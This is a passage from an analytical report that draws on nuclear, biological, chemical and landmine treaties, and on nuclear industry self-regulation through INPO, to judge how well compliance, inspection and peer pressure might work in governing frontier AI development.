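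North Korea did belong to the treaty. It joined in 1985 but delayed inspections until 1992, when the IAEA found inconsistencies in its plutonium records. It announced its withdrawal in 1993 but suspended the decision a day before it took effect. Under a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two new reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors, then left the treaty in January 2003. It argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice because it had already served 89 of the required 90 days in 1993. It first tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

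Better inspections would probably not have prevented most of these failures, because the weak term in the compliance condition was the loss if caught. Foreign governments suspected all four programmes well before they produced a reliable arsenal, although India's test came as a surprise. But those governments either valued the country as a friend or could not impose a penalty severe enough to stop it. North Korea, for example, could shell Seoul if attacked, and China kept the North Korean economy going.

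### Giving up a finished bomb

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then destroyed them. The apartheid government secretly made six in the 1970s and 1980s, when it was fighting Cuban and Soviet-backed forces in Angola and had few allies. By 1989 Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. President F. W. de Klerk decided to dismantle the weapons, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and announced in 1993 that the bombs had existed.

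Inspectors then examined years of production records and found no sign that South Africa had kept any material back. They could do this because the government wanted them to succeed. The inspections confirmed a decision to disarm that the government had already made for its own reasons. The bombs no longer served much purpose and were an obstacle to ending the country's isolation. Some historians also suspect that white leaders did not want to leave nuclear weapons to a government led by the African National Congress.

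Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine inherited Soviet nuclear weapons in 1991 and gave them up for economic help and security promises. Russia, which had made one of those promises to Ukraine, invaded it in 2014 and again in 2022. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, disarmed and was later overthrown and killed in 2011, after NATO bombed his forces. A government considering disarmament today would reasonably see it as more dangerous than South Africa did.

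### The system in 2026

Iran's case shows how enforcement can undermine compliance. An exiled opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and inspectors found that Iran had violated its treaty obligations. Wasil and colleagues point out that the IAEA can only report such a finding and that the UN Security Council has to decide on a punishment. The council imposed sanctions, and in 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme and close monitoring in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018 and reimposed its own sanctions while inspectors were still finding that Iran complied. Iran then began to break the limits, since complying no longer brought the promised relief.

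On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, and the United States later joined in. The strikes wrecked Iran's other enrichment plants. Inspectors have not been back to any of the bombed sites, and Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that 17 months later they still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material.

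The IAEA last estimated Iran's most sensitive uranium stockpile at 440.9 kilograms, as of the day the bombing began, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Most experts think that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran can now confirm how much is left or where it is. More nuclear sites came under attack in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

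At the IAEA's board meeting in November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that this reversed cause and effect and blamed the victim, according to the Iranian state broadcaster (PressTV, 2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Some Iranian lawmakers want to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty and submitted a bill to do so in September (PressTV, 2026, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*). Lawmakers were still debating withdrawal in November (Euronews, 2026, *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*).

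The attacks severely punished a suspected weapons programme and destroyed equipment that would take years to replace. But they also made a new programme much harder to detect. Other governments may conclude that letting inspectors in does not protect them from attack, or that only having a finished bomb would.

The members' latest five-yearly review of the treaty also failed. In May 2026, after four weeks of talks in New York, the conference president gave up on a joint statement, mainly because the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that sentence and wanted the statement to condemn the attacks on its facilities. Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that this was the third failure in a row, after disputes over a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction in 2015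 and a Ukrainian power station in 2022. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, thinks these conferences should not focus on regional issues.

Requiring consensus among so many members made agreement harder here. But the treaty's obligations do not depend on the statement, and no country left the treaty after members failed to agree on one in 2015 and 2022.

Limits on the largest arsenals have fared worse. The New START treaty capped American and Russian deployed long-range warheads at 1,550 each. Wasil and colleagues report that its inspections stopped during the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine, although both countries said they would stay within the limits. The treaty expired in February 2026. *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant,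 reports that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for the time being, while Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

China has little reason to accept a limit. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia. A freeze would keep China far behind, while equal limits would either require the other two to make huge cuts or allow China to build many more warheads.

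A third power also creates a mathematical problem. Two rivals can both be satisfied if each wants at least as many warheads as the other. But suppose there are three, and each wants at least as many as the other two combined:

a ≥ b + c, b ≥ a + c, c ≥ a + b

Adding these inequalities gives a + b + c ≥ 2(a + b + c), which is possible only if nobody has any warheads. Governments don't have to be this cautious, and Russia and China are unlikely to fear each other as much as they fear the United States. Still, this is one case where having more builders makes restraint harder, and going from two to three is enough to do so.

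The leaders of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Liang, 2026) reports that they announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but no steps towards limiting their arsenals. Putin said that their declaration would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Liang saw a small opening in Xi's not repeating China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

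### Safety among the states that kept their bombs

The non-proliferation system lets a few powerful states keep nuclear weapons while others are expected to go without. The United States and the Soviet Union could make it work because neither wanted more nuclear powers, both had allies that depended on them, and neither had to give up anything comparable. This is good evidence that great powers can stop most capable countries from building a weapon, but it gives little reason to think they would accept a rule that bound them equally.

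The treaty also has no rules on how a nuclear state should design, lock or launch its weapons, so each state sets its own standard. The United States requires that if a warhead's explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a significant nuclear explosion be below one in a million. It began fitting coded locks to weapons in Europe in the 1960s, while Britain used a simple mechanical key on some bombs until 1998. In a 1971 agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union each promised to maintain and improve its precautions against accidental or unauthorised use as it saw fit, but neither could inspect the other's precautions.

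The ban on spreading nuclear weapons can hinder efforts to make them safer. After 2001 the United States paid to help Pakistan secure its arsenal, but reportedly decided that legal restrictions prevented it from sharing its own coded locks. A rule that limited frontier AI to a few companies could similarly leave each of them free to decide how careful to be.

National precautions came close to failing several times. In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps needed to explode, and a government engineer later concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented a disaster. During the Cuban missile crisis the following year, American ships were harassing a Soviet submarine, and its captain reportedly wanted to prepare a nuclear torpedo until a fellow officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped calm him down. In 1979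 a training tape made American warning computers show a massive Soviet attack. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on clouds for five American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, guessed correctly that it was a false alarm.

Eighty years without a nuclear war is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because that record is consistent with a yearly risk of 1% or even 2%. The world would have had a 45% chance of avoiding nuclear war for 80 years if the risk had been 1% a year, and a 20% chance if it had been 2%.

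Luck probably explains less about why nuclear weapons did not spread, because that resulted from many separate decisions, often with a known cause such as an American threat. Luck still played a part. If Saddam Hussein had not invaded Kuwait in 1990, Iraq might have finished its bomb before anyone discovered how much inspectors had missed.

The four near-disasters all involved the two largest arsenals, so having few nuclear states does not guarantee safety. Having more would probably have been worse. Four nuclear states form six pairs that could go to war with each other, nine form 36, and the 25 that Kennedy feared would have formed 300. Most of those pairs would never have been enemies, but each hostile pair would have brought its own crises and false alarms, in countries with less experience of handling them.

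## Do weapons bans hold when cheating is hard to see?

Nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium and check that none is missing. Germs are much harder to account for, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from a tiny sample within weeks, using the kind of equipment that makes vaccines. Chemical weapons fall in between. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors, while inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 regularly visit private companies. Almost every country belongs to both treaties, so comparing them gives some idea of what inspections add.

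### A ban without inspectors

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council if they suspect another member of cheating, but the Soviet Union could veto any action against itself there. Since 1987, members have had to send yearly reports on their laboratories, vaccine plants and disease outbreaks, but no agency checks the reports. Wasil and colleagues found that the treaty's support office, which opened only in 2006, had three full-time staff.

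The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositaries, the governments that keep the official text and record who has joined. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* describes how the country began a huge expansion of its germ weapons programme just as it signed. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian maker of medicines. According to Wasil and colleagues, Biopreparat employed more than 50,000 people, and the programme prepared some germs for delivery by intercontinental missile. Chas (2022) recounts that the Soviet military also mass-produced virulent smallpox, although the Soviet Union had helped lead the campaign to eradicate the disease.

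In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States suspected a breach of the Biological Weapons Convention, but no other country had the right to inspect the site. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible.

Insiders exposed the Soviet biological weapons programme. Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and revealed that it was ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy chief, defected to the United States in 1992. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the programme that year and later let foreign experts visit some civilian sites, but Russia has never opened its main military biology laboratories to them.

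All three terms of the compliance condition favoured cheating. Many Soviet officials believed that the United States had secretly kept its own programme, which President Nixon had ended in 1969, so obeying the treaty seemed to mean falling behind. The chance of detection was low, and the Soviet programme stayed mostly hidden for 17 years after the treaty opened for signature. The loss from being caught was also small. After Pasechnik defected, the American and British governments confronted Mikhail Gorbachev in private and said little in public, because they didn't want to weaken him while the Cold War was ending.

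The pessimists are right that a single cheat can defeat a ban on something as dangerous as smallpox, but having fewer members would not have helped. If only the three depositaries had joined, the Soviet Union would have distrusted the United States just as much and could have hidden its laboratories just as easily. Limiting the spread of the technology to new countries would not have prevented the breach either, because the Soviet Union was a founding member with one of the world's oldest germ weapons programmes.

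### Why the 2001 protocol failed

Members began studying ways to verify the ban in 1991 and later negotiated a draft protocol. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would have visited some of them, and any member could have requested an investigation of a suspicious site or outbreak.

The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, argued that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", as Wasil and colleagues report. American officials also worried that inspectors would expose companies' trade secrets. Meeting both objections is hard, because inspectors with enough access to find a hidden weapons laboratory would also see more trade secrets.

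Mahley was probably right that the protocol would have missed some cheating, but inspections can deter cheating without catching all of it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the protocol had raised the chance of detection from 5% to 30%. The penalty needed to deter a government would then have fallen from more than 20 times what it stood to gain by cheating to a little over three times.

Iraq's experience suggests that inspectors can find a germ weapons programme if they have enough power. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq could not account for large imports of the nutrients used to grow bacteria. In 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin. But the inspectors needed four years, and Iraq's defeat gave them far more authority than any government would grant voluntarily.

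Malcolm Dando and Simon Whitby argue in CBW Magazine (2025) that the Biological Weapons Convention will eventually need declarations, visits and inspections like those for chemical weapons, but that its members are unlikely to strengthen it soon.

### How the chemical treaty reaches companies

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997 and has 193 members. Egypt, North Korea and South Sudan have not signed it, and Israel has signed but not ratified it. Eight members declared a total of 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW, 2025), which runs the inspections. They have since destroyed all of these weapons, and the United States was the last to finish, in July 2023.

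Destroying old weapons would achieve little if companies could easily make new ones. Many of the ingredients have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, can be used to make both ink and mustard gas. The treaty therefore sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. It also covers thousands of factories that make other organic chemicals, since a government might convert them to weapons production.

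A treaty binds states, not companies, so each member has to pass a law that applies the rules within its borders. Britain's law is the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, and the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2024 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2025) explains how it works:

1. Companies, universities and individuals that work with certain chemicals must tell the government what they make, use, import and export. A factory comes under the inspection rules if it makes more than 200 tonnes of organic chemicals a year, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine.
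2. A small government office collects this information from about 350 organisations and sends the national declaration to the OPCW.
3. The OPCW chooses sites to inspect, and their owners must let the inspectors in. Britain had ten inspections in 2024, one of them at the military site where it destroys old chemical weapons.
4. Anyone who wants to make or keep the most dangerous chemicals needs a licence. Eleven organisations received one in 2024, and the whole country may hold no more than one tonne of these chemicals.

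Someone who makes a chemical weapon in Britain can go to prison for life. The OPCW therefore doesn't have to punish thousands of companies itself, and existing law covers a new factory in Britain without a new agreement.

Trade gives countries another reason to join. Members may not trade Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members. When the US Senate considered ratification in 1997, the American chemical industry supported the treaty, partly because companies feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports. The American drug industry had no such incentive to support the biological protocol, and it opposed routine visits.

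The OPCW inspects only a small share of sites each year, and concentrates on the most dangerous chemicals:

| Type of site | Sites open to inspection | Inspections in 2024 | Average time between visits at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 (includes nerve agents; very few peaceful uses) | 28 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 (more peaceful uses) | 229 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 (often made in bulk for industry) | 374 | 10 | 37 years |
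| Other organic chemical plants | 4,441 | 137 | 32 years |
| All sites | 5,072 | 200 | 25 years |

The OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections a year before the pandemic and only about 80 in 2020 and 2021. Its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 in 2025 and plans for 210 in 2026 and 241 in 2027, but warns that travel costs and poor security could prevent the agency from completing the 2026 inspections. The pandemic and the budget affected the number of inspections much more than the number of factories did.

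An ordinary chemical plant has about a 3% chance of being inspected in any given year. Even if inspections always exposed a breach, the penalty would have to be more than 30 times the yearly cost of obeying to deter a company. The threat of life imprisonment is easily large enough, especially since a legitimate chemical company has almost nothing to gain by making nerve gas.

In 2024 inspectors found issues that needed further attention at 11 of the 200 sites. After 108 inspections, they recommended that companies or governments add information to their declarations. Trade records were much worse, with discrepancies in 567 of 807 large transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members. Most are probably bookkeeping errors, but a shipment diverted to a weapons programme could be hard to spot among them.

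This is good evidence that a treaty can impose inspections on thousands of companies in 80 countries, but weaker evidence that inspections could restrain companies with a lot to gain from cheating. Making chemical weapons doesn't help a paint manufacturer win customers, whereas an AI developer that skips a safety test may reach the market before its rivals.

A member that suspects another of running a secret programme can demand a challenge inspection at short notice, anywhere in that state's territory. According to Wasil and colleagues, the accused state cannot refuse, and the OPCW's 41-member council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. The procedure in MIRI's draft AI agreement is much weaker, because either the United States or China could veto a visit.

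However, no government is known to have requested a challenge inspection. An accuser might have to reveal its intelligence sources, would be embarrassed if the inspectors found nothing, and could face a retaliatory request. The right to request an inspection does little to deter cheating if nobody expects it to be used.

### Syria's hidden weapons

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed about 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons, which other countries helped remove and destroy. But President Bashar al-Assad kept some back. Flatoff (2026) recounts in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria* that Assad's government attacked the town of Khan Shaykhun with sarin in 2017, and that a chlorine attack hit Douma in 2018.

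Inspectors suspected almost from the start that Syria's chemical weapons declaration was incomplete. Under questioning, Syria amended it 20 times, adding a production plant, four research centres and six chemical warfare agents. By the end of 2024 the OPCW had raised 26 issues with the declaration and resolved only seven.

Punishment was much weaker than detection. The United States launched air strikes after the 2017 and 2018 attacks, but they were limited and did not threaten Assad's rule. Russia blocked action at the UN Security Council and, according to CSIS's *Reviving Chemical Weapons Accountability in a Multipolar World*, tried to discredit the OPCW. The OPCW's members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until April 2021. Formal blame often came even later. Investigators concluded only in January 2026 that a Syrian helicopter had dropped a chemical cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October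 2016.

Assad was fighting to stay in power, so giving up a weapon he thought would help him may have seemed a huge sacrifice. Even knowing he would be caught would not have made him comply if he expected the punishment to be only a few air strikes and the loss of a vote.

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government invited the inspectors back. In 2026 they found undeclared weapons, including rockets of the type used in Ghouta. More than 100 sites may have had some part in the old programme, and the OPCW had visited only 20 of them by March. Verification is difficult even with a cooperative government. In January, inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and learned that someone had removed the cylinders a month earlier and reportedly destroyed them at a scrapyard.

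Some of the penalties have also disappeared. In June 2025 the United States lifted sanctions on 266 employees of the research centre that had been central to Syria's chemical weapons programme, without explaining why (Koblentz, Earnhardt and Keep, 2026, *Why Did the United States Lift Sanctions on Assad’s Chemical Weapons Scientists?*). Lawfare's *Chemical Security Is National Security* reported in October 2026 that the United States had also stopped funding work to find and destroy chemical weapons.

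The treaty still did some good in Syria. It took most of the sarin ingredients and mustard gas away from a government that was willing to use them. Most of the later attacks used chlorine, which is less lethal but very hard to ban because water companies and factories need it.

### Novichok and other poisons

In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all its declared chemical weapons, almost 40,000 tonnes of them. Five months later a nerve agent nearly killed Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury. The agent was a Novichok, one of a family of poisons that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. Dawn Sturgess, who lived nearby, died that summer after spraying herself with Novichok from a discarded perfume bottle.

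Laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed within weeks which poison the attackers had used. Russia denied responsibility, but Britain charged three Russian military intelligence officers, and more than 20 countries expelled a total of about 150 Russian diplomats. In 2019 the treaty's members added Novichoks to Schedule 1.

The penalties didn't prevent another attack. In 2020 a Novichok nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He died in a Russian prison in 2024, and in February 2026 five European governments concluded that he had been killed with the toxin epibatidine. The toxin is not on any of the treaty's lists, but the OPCW's director-general said that any toxic chemical used to kill someone counts as a chemical weapon. Russia also lost its seat on the OPCW's council, a mild penalty for a country already under heavy sanctions over Ukraine.

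Routine inspections are almost useless against assassins, who need only a tiny amount of poison. Detection after an attack can be very good, but the OPCW has no general power to identify the culprit. Its members gave it that power for Syria. In Ukraine, its tests have repeatedly found a riot control agent in samples from the battlefield. The Chemical Weapons Convention prohibits using such agents as a method of warfare, but the OPCW could not say who was responsible without a new decision by its members.

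Russia's record under the two treaties is a rough test of what inspectors achieve. The Soviet Union ran a germ weapons programme that employed tens of thousands of people, under a treaty that had no inspectors. Russia later destroyed a huge chemical arsenal under the treaty that did have them, but apparently kept the ability to make small amounts of nerve agent. The test is far from perfect, because the Soviet Union collapsed in between and the United States paid for part of the destruction. Still, it fits the idea that inspectors make a large programme hard to hide but easily miss a small one. That would be enough to prevent most chemical warfare, but not to control a weakest-link risk, where one small undetected breach can cause a catastrophe.

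### Whether armies had any use for chemical weapons

Governments may have given up weapons mainly because they no longer wanted them, and inspections may have contributed little. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Biological and Chemical Weapons* mentions a general view that chemical weapons are of little military use.

There is a good deal of evidence that chemical weapons had limited military value. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1% of the military dead. Wind could blow it back at the attackers, and masks protected many of the defenders. The United States began planning to destroy its older chemical weapons in 1985, eight years before the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature. By then both it and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons, a much more powerful deterrent.

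Chemical weapons can be very effective against people without masks. Iraq used them extensively against Iranian troops in the 1980s and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians in a single attack on Halabja in 1988. Assad used them in Syria to terrorize people in rebel-held towns. Both governments evidently thought the weapons were worth having.

Governments can also disagree about the military value of the same weapon. Nixon gave up germ weapons partly because his advisers thought the United States didn't need them, yet Soviet leaders, who also had nuclear weapons, built the largest germ weapons programme in history. Low military value was not enough to make governments comply, so the biological convention needed inspectors.

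The United States probably complied so readily mainly because chemical weapons have little value to modern armies, which also made it easier for Russia to comply. Keeping the rule meant giving up little, so a modest chance of detection and a modest penalty were enough to meet the compliance condition. Inspections probably helped too, since each country would have been less willing to destroy its last weapons if it couldn't check on the other. But the treaty succeeded with a weapon that most generals didn't want, so it is much weaker evidence about technologies that governments and companies value highly, which frontier AI more closely resembles.

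### Leaving the landmine treaty

Landmines are cheap and help a small army slow down a large one, so a country with a dangerous neighbour gives up more by banning them. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits members from using, making, storing or transferring mines that a person sets off by stepping on or approaching them. China, Russia and the United States never joined, but Russia's western neighbours gradually did (Delval and Rogers, 2026, *Legality and Reality*). Lithuania ratified the treaty in 2003, Estonia and Latvia joined in the next two years, and Finland and Poland followed in 2012. Finland then destroyed about a million mines.

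After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to reconsider their membership in the Ottawa landmine treaty. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left that December, Finland on 10 January 2026 (Ukrinform 2026, *Finland officially withdraws from Ottawa landmine treaty*), and Poland in February. Abramson (2026), in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty*, calls this the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty. Finland, Lithuania and Poland also planned to start making mines again.

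Better inspections could not have stopped these countries from leaving, because they weren't hiding anything. The treaty lets a member leave with six months' notice, and the other members could do little more than express "regret". In the compliance condition, the Russian threat greatly increased the burden of keeping the rule, while the penalty for leaving openly stayed close to zero. These countries had obeyed the rules for 13 to 22 years, but the rules stopped binding them within a year of the ministers' recommendation.

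Ukraine went further and announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, because the treaty does not let a country withdraw while it is at war. The other members replied that the treaty does not allow suspension either, but they had no practical way to make Ukraine comply and were unlikely to punish a country for defending itself against an invasion. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) warned in November that new use and production were undermining the ban.

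The treaty had 166 members before the withdrawals, including two that joined in 2025, the same year that the five gave notice. The five all border Russia, which had never accepted the ban and was laying mines on a huge scale in Ukraine. Their decisions depended on what Russia did, and would probably have been the same whether the treaty had 20 members or 190.

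## Did nuclear power operators police one another?

Weapons treaties bind governments, but most frontier AI developers are companies. Nuclear power is the closest precedent for a safety standard that many companies share. Dozens of organisations run reactors, and a serious accident at any one harms the rest. Operators in the United States built a system for inspecting and grading one another.

### The faults in the Soviet reactor

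The RBMK was a large Soviet reactor that used graphite to sustain a chain reaction and water to carry away the heat. Water also absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, so if too much of it boiled into steam, the reaction could speed up and boil even more water. Operators shut the reactor down by lowering rods that absorb neutrons. But a length of graphite hung below each rod, with more than a metre of water beneath it when the rod was fully raised. As the rod descended, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the reactor. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power there.

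On 30 November 1975, an accident at the first RBMK reactor, near Leningrad, destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. A report by Soviet investigators, included in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), found that a ministry commission had understood by 1976 that the design was at fault, but that nobody told the people in charge of running the other RBMKs.

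Operators did receive a new rule to shut the reactor down if the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods remained in the core. Anatoly Dyatlov, who supervised the test that destroyed the Chernobyl reactor, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was for controlling how power was distributed inside the reactor. Dyatlov went to prison for his part in the disaster, so he had a motive to blame the designers. But the IAEA's experts also concluded that operators poorly understood why the rule mattered for safety.

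In 1983, engineers discovered the fault in the rods while starting up two new reactors, one in Lithuania and one at Chernobyl. The chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to change the design, but never did. Many people apparently thought the conditions for a dangerous surge would never occur. Those conditions arose at the same Chernobyl reactor on 26 April 1986, during a test with almost all the rods raised. Nobody knows for certain what started the surge, but lowering the rods probably made it much worse. The explosion and radiation sickness killed about 30 people within months. Less than six weeks after the accident, the designers announced a list of improvements, several of which engineers had proposed years before.

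This supports the pessimists' claim that people build things they know to be dangerous, but not their claim about numbers. One state designed, built, ran and inspected all 15 RBMKs then in operation, and no rival was about to overtake it. The Soviet Union had no independent regulator that could resist the pressure to produce electricity, and no reliable way for one plant to learn from another's accidents.

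### What American utilities did after Three Mile Island

American utilities were also bad at sharing warnings. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation as a result but realised their mistake in time. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wanted to alert its other customers, but the warning never reached them. On 28 March 1979 the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The operators there misread the situation for more than two hours, and about half the reactor core melted. Little radiation escaped, and the accident probably killed nobody.

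A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, as well as obey stricter federal rules. That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Three decades later, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. By then INPO covered 26 utilities with 104 reactors at 66 sites and inspected each site every two years.

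An inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other utilities who joined for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data and two weeks at the site, where they watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined everything from maintenance to training. INPO then passed on useful lessons to the other plants without naming the inspected plant.

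INPO also gave each plant a grade from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them every plant's grade. Between 80% and 90% of plants got a 1 or a 2. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain why on the spot. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1, which one former executive compared to winning an Academy Award.

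Grades affected utilities' insurance premiums as well as their pride. The utilities jointly owned the company that insured their plants against damage, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, and it charged less for plants with good grades. A utility that left INPO would probably have lost this insurance, and none ever left. INPO also matched the industry's salaries, which avoided the problem Karpf raised about the pay of AI evaluators. Its 2010 budget was $99 million, or less than $1 million per reactor. Because the utilities provided that money, the Union of Concerned Scientists questioned whether INPO could be impartial.

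INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. INPO kept its grades from the public, but it met NRC officials four times a year and told them about serious problems at particular plants.

### Why the utilities cared about each other's plants

Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other* explains why the utilities cooperated. Before Three Mile Island, each utility behaved like an "independent barony". Afterwards, they realised that the public and the regulator would punish all of them for one company's accident. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) calls their shared reputation a public good, meaning that every utility benefits from it, including those that do nothing to protect it.

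Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 26 utilities has an independent 1% chance of a serious accident each year. Each utility then has a 22% chance of being harmed by an accident at another company. If inspections halved everyone's risk, that chance would fall to about 12%. With only five utilities, it would be about 4% even without inspections. Contrary to the pessimists' argument, a larger industry therefore gives each member a stronger reason to want the others inspected.

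But the same numbers also give each utility a reason to free-ride, because it pays the whole cost of making its own plants safer while the other 25 share the benefit. Shared reputation makes companies want their rivals to be careful, but does much less to make them careful themselves. To close that gap, the group must be able to impose a real loss on a careless member.

Companies that share a reputation may also protect it by hiding problems. Trout recounts that Three Mile Island's owner sued the reactor's manufacturer, and embarrassing facts about both began to emerge. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they abruptly did.

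### Peach Bottom

INPO's hardest test came at Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran and owned jointly with other utilities. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. Inspectors had found declining performance in December 1984, and a year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest grade. The chief executive received both sets of findings in person, but managers were defensive and the plant kept running.

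The regulator, the NRC, was also worried. In June 1986 it fined the company $200,000 for a series of operator errors, a trivial sum compared with the cost of closing two reactors. INPO raised the grade to a 4 that autumn.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. Its operators had been sleeping on duty, and the NRC no longer had "reasonable assurance" that they would run it safely, according to its *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). Witnesses later described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everyone there was asleep.

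The oil spill commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown, but Pate's letter gives a different account. Philadelphia Electric had hired six General Electric engineers to make its operators more professional. The engineers told the company's managers what they saw and, when nothing changed, told the NRC.

INPO had much more influence once the plant was shut. The company blamed its operators, and its president told Pate that consultants had found no fault with head office, but the head of the consulting firm told Pate the opposite the next day. In September 1987 INPO again gave the plant a 5, and the NRC's chairman publicly scolded the company's executives. In his January letter, Pate called the operators' behaviour "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and dismissed the latest reorganisation because it left the same managers in charge. He asked the company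 to send copies of the letter to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the NRC.

The company's president, John Austin (1988), forwarded the letter to the NRC on 29 January with a note that it raised "no new substantive issues". He resigned five days later, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and other senior executives also lost their jobs. The plant did not restart until 1989.

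INPO detected the trouble at Peach Bottom more than two years before the shutdown but couldn't make the company fix it. Peer pressure worked only after the regulator had closed the plant and the company needed INPO's good opinion to reopen it. The case is good evidence that self-policing can strengthen a regulator, but not that it can replace one.

### Whether American plants became safer

American plants improved greatly after 1980, according to the industry's own figures in the Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Power Plant Performance* (1998):

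| Average for US plants | 1980 | 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity produced, as a share of the maximum possible | 54% | 70% |
| Unplanned automatic shutdowns in about a year of operation | 7.3 | Almost none |
| Workers' total radiation exposure per boiling water reactor (man-rem) | 859 | 184 |
| Workers' total radiation exposure per pressurised water reactor (man-rem) | 417 | 124 |

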